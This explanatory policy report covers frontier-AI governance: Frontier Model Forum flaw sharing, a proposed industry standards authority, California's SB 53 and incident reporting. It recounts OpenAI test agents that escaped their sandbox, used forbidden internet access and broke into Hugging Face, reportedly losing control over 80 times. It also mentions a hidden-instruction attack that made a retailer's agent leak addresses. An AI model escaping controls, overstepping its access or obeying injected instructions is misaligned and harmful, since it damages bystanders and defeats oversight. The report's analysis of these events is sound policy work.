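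The Forum says that sharing has led its members to make concrete improvements, which seems plausible, but it does not say how many warnings they exchange or how quickly they act on them. The sharing agreement is not public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment by someone broadly in favour of the Forum, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. A member might be able to withhold information about its worst flaws for years and remain in good standing.

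Members have also used the channel to counter distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways in April 2026 to detect Chinese companies that distill American models. Meserole told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so there is a real safety reason to stop it. But it also lets competitors catch up cheaply, and the three companies would have wanted to stop it anyway. Sharing this information is also delicate under competition law, because rivals that pool evidence about suspicious customers are not far from deciding together whom to refuse. Meserole said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

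### What customers and the public hear

The Forum's 2025 announcement restricted the shared information to its members. In February 2026 it planned a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models). In May it was still working on this and exploring ways to share with governments. Cohere, Mistral, SpaceXAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not members. If a member discovers that a jailbreak also works on Alibaba's Qwen, the agreement gives it no way to warn Alibaba or companies that run Qwen on their own servers, such as Airbnb.

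The Forum publishes reports on its website about capabilities, risks and good practice, which both the public and deployers can read. Deployers also benefit when a member repairs its model, once the new version reaches them. But nobody has to tell the retailer about the receipt trick, so it won't know to search its old emails for suspicious receipts and may never discover that the agent sent an attacker fifty addresses in May.

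It makes sense to keep the full instructions for an attack secret, and deployers could manage without them. They mainly need to know which versions are affected, what to look for in their logs and whether they should switch something off for now. Software companies often send customers this kind of notice before they publish the details of a weakness. The Forum plans to distribute more safety tools and resources, including some that are too sensitive to publish, and large integrators and deployers would be sensible recipients.

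Governments may not hear of the flaws either. The Forum argues that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also thinks voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and early warning signs. This is probably right for most small findings. But six companies could all know about a serious flaw while the authorities do not, so it matters how well the separate reporting laws work.

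### A standards authority, first with the government and then without it

In June, Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions, but by September three of the Forum's six members were planning one.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which supervises them under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposed body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, for tests of skills such as hacking and of behaviour such as deception.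 Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the US government had recently frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and that Anthropic then negotiated their release for two and a half weeks with no established rules. Hassabis wanted the planned standards body to start work before the end of the year.

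Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block releases, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). But Hassabis's version quickly found support. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) lists among its backers Microsoft's chief executive and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

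The version with government involvement then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site summarising The Information's reporting, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies had begun discussions before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay.

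On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its planned tasks, as Wallstreetcn describes them, are to:

- support tests by third parties before developers release a model;
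- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The plan differs from Hassabis's proposal in several ways:

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reported plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes | No |
| Who tests the models | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided whether the body would run tests itself |
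| If a model fails | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not specified |
| Who takes part | Any developer of a frontier model | Membership rules undecided |

In late September the three companies were still discussing who should lead the authority. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Others they discussed included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes. The companies had not yet contacted everyone they were considering.

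Without the government, the standards body could only ask companies to comply or write penalties into its membership contracts, whereas FINRA's authority rests on federal law. The antitrust problem would also be harder. Hassabis suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Under federal supervision, the companies could have argued that they were carrying out public policy. A slowdown coordinated by a body that three rivals set up for themselves would look a lot like the agreement the chatbot subscribers are suing over.

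### Would the authority be any good?

Supporters mainly want something that can start soon and keep up with the technology. Hassabis would update the tests about every quarter, which no legislature could do, and have industry pay for the experts and computing power. Common standards would also help companies further down the supply chain. If every developer used the same definition of an incident and the same rules for auditors, the retailer could compare suppliers without working out what each meant by "independently tested".

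#### Developers outside the group

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who gets to write them and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Developers of open-weight models have a similar worry. Wallstreetcn reports that the working group did not expect Meta and many open-model developers to be in the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. By then the founders would have chosen the benchmarks and procedures. A month's wait before release, or an expensive audit, would also burden a small developer more than it would Google.

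Some stricter rules for open models would be reasonable, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. That is also a reason to involve open-model developers before the rules are finished, because they know which safeguards survive further training and which checks are impossible once the weights are public. Hassabis proposed seats for open-source representatives, and the companies could still keep that part of the plan.

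#### Marking their own work

FINRA is not a very encouraging precedent. Kahn describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms on securities lawsuits. The study looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year FINRA applied the label to no firms, though SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly.

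An authority for frontier AI could be in an even weaker position. If three companies provide most of its money, failing one company's flagship model would put a large part of its budget at risk. A board with an independent majority, which Hassabis told Axios he had in mind, would help, as would fixing each company's contribution several years ahead so that none could cut it after a bad result. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for a clear path from voluntary to compulsory standards and for independent audits of whether companies meet them. The September plan includes auditors but, as Stan notes, has no definite provisions for enforcement.

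Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, mentions two other ways to involve outsiders. A bipartisan bill in the House, which OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk has suggested that developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but they would also get an early look at each other's products, which raises the same problems with trade secrets and competition law.

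#### Overlap with the government's testing centre

The US government already tests frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, it has also run a classified benchmarking process since June. Some members of the companies' working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to supplement its work. Their doubts have some basis, since CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, amid disputes within the administration over who should lead on AI.

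A second set of tests may catch what the first misses. But if both bodies run similar tests and only one finds a problem, a developer could publish the more favourable result. Government testers may also have access to classified knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, that a private body cannot easily get. A sensible division would leave tests that need such knowledge to CAISI and let the authority concentrate on incident rules and auditors, where it would duplicate less. As of September, the companies had not settled how to divide the work. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worries without solving the underlying problem.

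### A seat for the companies that use the models

Hassabis's essay reserves board seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and Axios adds industry and government. Neither mentions a seat for integrators or deployers. "Industry" could include a hospital group or a software firm, and in late September the companies had not yet decided who could join the planned authority. Google also builds products on its own models, so the founders know something about integration. But unlike the firm behind the hiring tool, Google can ask an in-house model team about a test result.

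One can argue against giving deployers such a seat. A hospital has little to contribute to testing AI models for nerve-agent risks, and every additional member makes it harder to keep dangerous details secret. Deployers are also so numerous, and their needs so different, that any one of them would represent the rest poorly.

These objections are convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, but much less convincing for the authority's other tasks. The incident rules will determine whether a developer has to warn its customers or only the authority. The rules for auditors could determine whether a customer may read an audit before signing a contract. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs clearly assigned responsibilities and channels for telling the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks.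 Integrators and deployers are among those outsiders. They could sit on the committees that write the incident and audit rules without seeing any jailbreaks, and they would be the members most likely to ask what happens to the retailer after six developers have learned about the receipt trick.

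## California's frontier AI law: what the public and deployers get to see

The Frontier Model Forum's members decide who hears about the flaws they find. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, takes part of that choice away from developers by making them publish some safety information about their largest models. Anyone can read it, including the furniture retailer. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety tests and annual outside audits, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch", because it relies mainly on transparency. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

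### Whom the law covers

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. A company that has trained or started to train such a "frontier model" is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

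The law covers almost no one further down the value chain. The definition appears to require a company to use the threshold amount of computing power itself, so the company that taught a model legal terminology with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would reach only 12% of the California threshold. SB 53 doesn't require the hospital, the hiring firm or the retailer to publish anything, or the developer to send them anything, so they get the same information as the public.

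The law also deals with a narrow class of harm. According to the National Law Review, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A vision model that misses cancers on darker skin harms patients one at a time, so its developer probably doesn't have to mention the problem, however many patients it harms.

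### What developers publish, and what only the state sees

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the framework's main contents: how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who is in charge of that work, how the developer protects its systems, and how it follows national and international standards. The framework must also cover the risks of models that the developer's own staff use.

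Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, the long safety document that many developers already publish with new models, can serve as this report.

| Information | Who supplies it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | Everyone |
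| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and whether outside evaluators took part | Large frontier developers | Everyone, after redactions |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Everyone, after redactions |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models in use inside the company | Large frontier developers | The state |

The retailer could use the contact details to ask how often the model obeys hidden instructions. The developer doesn't have to answer, whereas signatories of the EU Code promise to answer integrators within 14 days.

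SB 53 sets no standard for how detailed a summary has to be. One developer could describe its tests for cyberattack skills in ten pages and another in two sentences, so differences between their summaries might reflect how the companies write more than how their models differ.

Developers may redact either document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

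The summaries on internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services. *SB 53* exempts these summaries and incident reports from the Public Records Act, under which Californians can request government documents. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised annual reports.

The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a $500 million-a-year company, while the EU's maximum fine for developers is at least 3%.

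### The Carnegie Endowment's report on the first year

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. Its starting point is that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting for proof could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the reasons behind those practices. Government bodies are then supposed to check the developers' claims.

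The report is more a guide for the officials implementing the law than an assessment of what each company disclosed. It examines which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how the state should sort the incident reports it receives. Singer and colleagues observe that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models exploiting previously unknown software weaknesses and gaining access to outside databases. They recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

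Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in SB 53. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before they moved, but their new jobs are still relevant when weighing the report's advice to build on the law.

So far, California has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Outsiders can check that a framework exists and that a report came out with a model, but not whether the summary fairly reflects the tests or whether staff follow the framework when a release date is near. Moses argues that companies consistently underestimate threats in their own risk reports and leave out important facts, such as cases of AI agents getting out of control.

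Two newer California laws cover who could check developers. SB 813 sets up state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, with independence standards that start in 2029. But Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends changing this. Under the November proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and developers would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

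### Claude models below the threshold

An outsider may not be able to tell whether SB 53 covers a particular model. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. The paper is about measuring and slowing AI progress, not about California, but SB 53 uses the same figure as its threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also gives this figure.

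The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, as the law's count does, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online forum post. If so, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under SB 53, and the law did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them.

Anthropic is probably still covered. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above it. Another user, replying to the forum post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would have to publish a framework, plus reports for those models. But a developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue, because the $500 million test only separates large frontier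 developers from other frontier developers.

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a less efficient rival uses 3 × 10²⁶ to train a model that is worse at everything, including cyberattacks. Only the rival has to publish a report. The first company may publish one voluntarily, but it can leave out whatever it likes. EU law would presume that both models pose systemic risk.

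Outsiders have mostly had to guess at these numbers. Our World in Data presents estimates by the research group Epoch AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks highest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Kaplan adds that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so someone who relied on them could have accused Anthropic of withholding a report that it was never required to produce.

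#### A threshold that drifts

The problem will grow as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly supports the law, warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models as powerful as the ones it was meant to catch, while still covering older, inefficient ones. It cites a historical pattern of efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in 16 months and fall outside the law. Developers would need 3.2 doublings, or a little over four years, to match GPT-6 Astra with a model below the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this estimate may be too slow, since some frontier models are already below the threshold.

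The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on computing power is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

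The alternatives also have faults. A lower figure, such as the EU's 10²⁵, would cover more models for now but become outdated in the same way. Tests of dangerous skills would measure the danger much better, but a developer can run them only once there is a model to test. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

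It might be simpler to cover the most capable models of any company that already counts as a large frontier developer, regardless of how much computing power each model took. That would bring in the missing Claude models without a new threshold, but it would not cover a small company that trains a dangerous model with little computing power. The legislature foresaw that case and wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day need another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

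### Who can use a published report

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) advises companies to work out who will read a report and what decision it should help that reader make. Benchmark scores, for instance, may be useful to researchers and customers but probably mean little to investors. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.

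Earlier in 2026, Partnership on AI published draft recommendations to help companies decide which of AI's effects, risks and opportunities to disclose in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The recommendations were written particularly with investors in mind. Unlike SB 53, such reports could cover companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. A shareholder in the furniture retailer could find out how much of the business depends on the complaints agent and which director is responsible for its risks. The recommendations are voluntary and were still open for comment in September.

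Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 has quite different readers. It describes misuse of Anthropic's models that the company disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and work on weapons guidance software in Yemen. Allison-Hope and Wallace write that such reports should help governments, security teams and other developers find and stop similar threats. A rival developer can search its own logs for similar misuse. The retailer can do little with the information except perhaps ask its supplier whether anyone is watching for misuse.

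A single transparency report under SB 53 has to serve all its readers. A developer might report, for example, that its model completed six of the ten stages of a simulated cyberattack and that a filter now blocks most requests for help with such attacks.

A *regulator* can compare the result with the limit in the developer's framework. If the developer promised extra protection from stage five onwards, the state can ask what that protection was, and go to court if the developer misled the public. It would also want the test records, because the "six of ten" result may depend on how hard the testers tried.

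The retailer, as the deployer, has fewer options. It could choose another model, stop its agent from running code, or quote the report when it negotiates its contract. But it still doesn't know how the model handles a delivery receipt with hidden instructions, and it can compare two suppliers only if they ran similar tests.

A rival developer may benefit most from the report because it has the staff and models to act on it. It could reuse the test or build a similar filter, which would make its own model safer. It also learns roughly how capable the competing model is and what that model's developer considered safe enough to release, which might tempt it to rush.

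The prompts that got past the filter would be useful to the regulator and the rival, but also to anyone planning an attack.

### Who decides what to remove

Security is therefore a good reason for redaction, at least in the public version. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker but still valid reason, because a developer that has to reveal its training methods to explain a risk has an incentive to look for fewer risks or write less down. Some people would add that helping every competitor catch up makes the race between developers more dangerous.

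The company that chooses what to remove also benefits from removing it. A bad test result may be both sensitive and embarrassing, and readers can't tell which reason led the developer to cut it. The developer's description of what it removed is of limited help, since a company that stretches "trade secret" to cover an embarrassing result can use the same label in its description.

A voluntary assessment from November shows how much evidence redactions can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still share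 its highest-level conclusions about risk.

METR had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

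SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to do even what METR did. California could change that by requiring developers to file the unredacted reports with the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives confidential summaries from them. The office would need staff who can judge whether a trade secret is real. An SB 813 verifier could do the same work, as long as the developer couldn't pick the most lenient one.

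In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents. This is more than SB 53 requires of anyone, but Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, and its competitors don't have to copy it.

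Either kind of checker could also help deployers, for instance by confirming to the retailer that none of the missing pages were about attacks on agents like its own.

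## Incidents: who learns of a failure, and when

A developer writes its transparency report before most of a model's failures have happened. Once the model is in use, the people who see the harm are usually further down the value chain. Suppose a hospital's skin cancer tool misses one melanoma a month on average, and in May it misses three. If the misses are independent, three or more will occur by chance in about 8% of months, so the doctors could reasonably attribute it to chance. But if 20 hospitals use the same model and each has three misses, the total is 60 instead of the expected 20, and the probability of this by chance is less than one in a trillion. A developer that hears from all 20 hospitals knows something has changed, perhaps because of an update it made in April.

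The developer can also do more about a failure than a hospital can. A hospital can stop using the tool or have a second doctor check each result, while the developer can look for the cause in the training data, correct the model and replace every copy it controls. The hospital's report therefore has to reach the developer before anyone can repair the model, and a warning has to reach other hospitals to protect their patients in the meantime. The main reporting rules mostly cover what companies tell the authorities, rather than what developers and hospitals tell each other.

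### The reporting routes

Commitment 9 of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
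| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If a patient dies in January and the developer first hears of it on 1 March, its report is due on 11 March. A developer that hears nothing has no deadline, so the Code's signatories also promise to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to tell modifiers, integrators and users about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the developer or the authorities. The Code does not oblige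 the hospital to use those channels, and a developer that has not set one up has none to tell the hospital about.

The AI Act has its own reporting duties for high-risk products such as the hiring tool, which start in December 2027. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the software firm first and then the authorities, and the firm must also report to the authorities. If the firm finds that the tool breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct or withdraw the tool and inform the employers that use it. But if the fault lies in the language model, other firms' hiring tools may have it too, and the Act does not appear to require the software firm to tell the model's developer.

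California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers submit their reports confidentially, according to the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office shares the contents with the governor and members of the legislature, though their versions may omit material that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

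| Route | Who reports | Who receives the report | Who has to warn other deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nobody |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer and provider of the product | National authorities; the deployer also tells the provider | The provider, if the product breaks the Act's requirements |
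| SB 53 | Frontier developer, or a member of the public | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody |

A developer that writes to the AI Office after two days may still be guessing at the cause, so its first report need not go to every customer. But the other 19 hospitals would benefit from a short warning that the tool may be missing melanomas on darker skin, so that a doctor checks those cases in the meantime. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that governments should have the power to pass information on to vulnerable companies, because most of the work is in producing a report and it makes little sense to then leave it in one agency's files.

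### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and closed the test environment off from the internet. The AI agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to look for the answers. The two companies' statements make it possible to work out who knew what, and when:

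| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage in an internal service |
| 10–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, stops it, reports it to law enforcement and tells the public |
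| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its models as the cause |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report, and two outside organisations publish their own |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the model they ran on. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a public incident database entry dated 20 July, classed the breach as an AI incident a day before anyone outside the two companies could have known whose AI it was.

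OpenAI's tests were still running when Hugging Face made its announcement, and for the next three days the agents moved further into OpenAI's own network. If Hugging Face had known on 16 July which developer to call, OpenAI could have stopped the tests sooner. OpenAI could also have read the announcement and checked whether its own hacking tests were involved.

The earlier delay was inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's August summary, says that the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. They rebuilt the damaged service and restarted the tests. OpenAI also has a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached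 Hugging Face.

#### Who else heard

Several other parties needed to know about the incident. OpenAI (2026), in its statement of 21 July and later updates, reported that it had told the maker of a software product about an unknown flaw that the agents had used, so the maker could fix it for all its customers. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more during other tests, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and promised to contact any customers whose data the agents had reached. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

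Companies that build on OpenAI's models had to rely on the public statements. One of the models in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers, so the furniture retailer might well have been running its complaints agent on it. According to the August summary, in a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. The retailer wrote its own instructions and connected its own tools, so it can't assume that its agent gets the same benefit. It would have to test the agent or ask OpenAI.

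Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but its suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It switched to Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the logs to an outside company. OpenAI afterwards gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security teams. A deployer would do better to arrange such access before an incident, since approval may take longer than the attack.

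#### Why the law did not require a report

OpenAI published its account voluntarily. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that SB 53 arguably didn't require the company to report the incident, and neither did the similar laws in New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident in the same words. Each law lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

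The Hugging Face intrusion might meet each part of that definition, but it clearly meets none. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they "deceived" the company depends on what counts as deception by a machine. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, but not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the definition's last part was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

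A state official reached the same conclusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Sixteen days later, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. That description makes it easier to argue that the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe, but by then the 15 days for reporting it had passed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

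The EU Code would have been stricter if it applied. Its deadline for reporting a cyberattack is five days, so OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July, five days after it made the connection. It is unclear whether the rules cover models that a company is still testing, and the same doubt affects the AI Office's current inquiries.

Arnold and Llerena consider the American definition circular. The law requires a report only if a model deceived its developer or an incident points to a larger danger, but the developer often can't tell whether either is true until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead make companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced skills in areas such as hacking and biology, or that expose a security failure. To reduce the burden, they would let a company in the middle of an emergency send a short notice first and the details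 later, and let companies combine less serious incidents in a periodic report without naming anyone.

This would produce more reports of minor events, and a small state office might miss the important ones among them. Still, too many reports seems a better error than too few, because SB 53 requires little more in each report than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Answering the questions that outsiders asked in July, such as how hard it was to escape from the test environment and whether there had been earlier warnings, would take investigators with the power to demand answers.

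### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has such powers and says OpenAI resisted them. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for documents on 30 September. On 16 November the state filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

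Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state's demands for information produced little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, a state attorney general with a subpoena learned little more about most of the incidents than the public could have found online. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

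The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Blycha and colleagues list the practices that the unfair competition claim covers:

- creating a public nuisance;
- making misleading public statements about the safety of OpenAI's development and testing;
- causing or allowing agents to enter other companies' computer systems without permission;
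- developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

On this theory, a developer owes duties to people who never bought anything from it. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models when the agents attacked it. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments. The state also calls the attack foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. Only OpenAI could have stopped the test, so under both control and foreseeability, two of Teichmann's principles for dividing duties, the duty here falls on the developer. This case has none of the difficulties of the complaints agent, in which four companies had separate parts.

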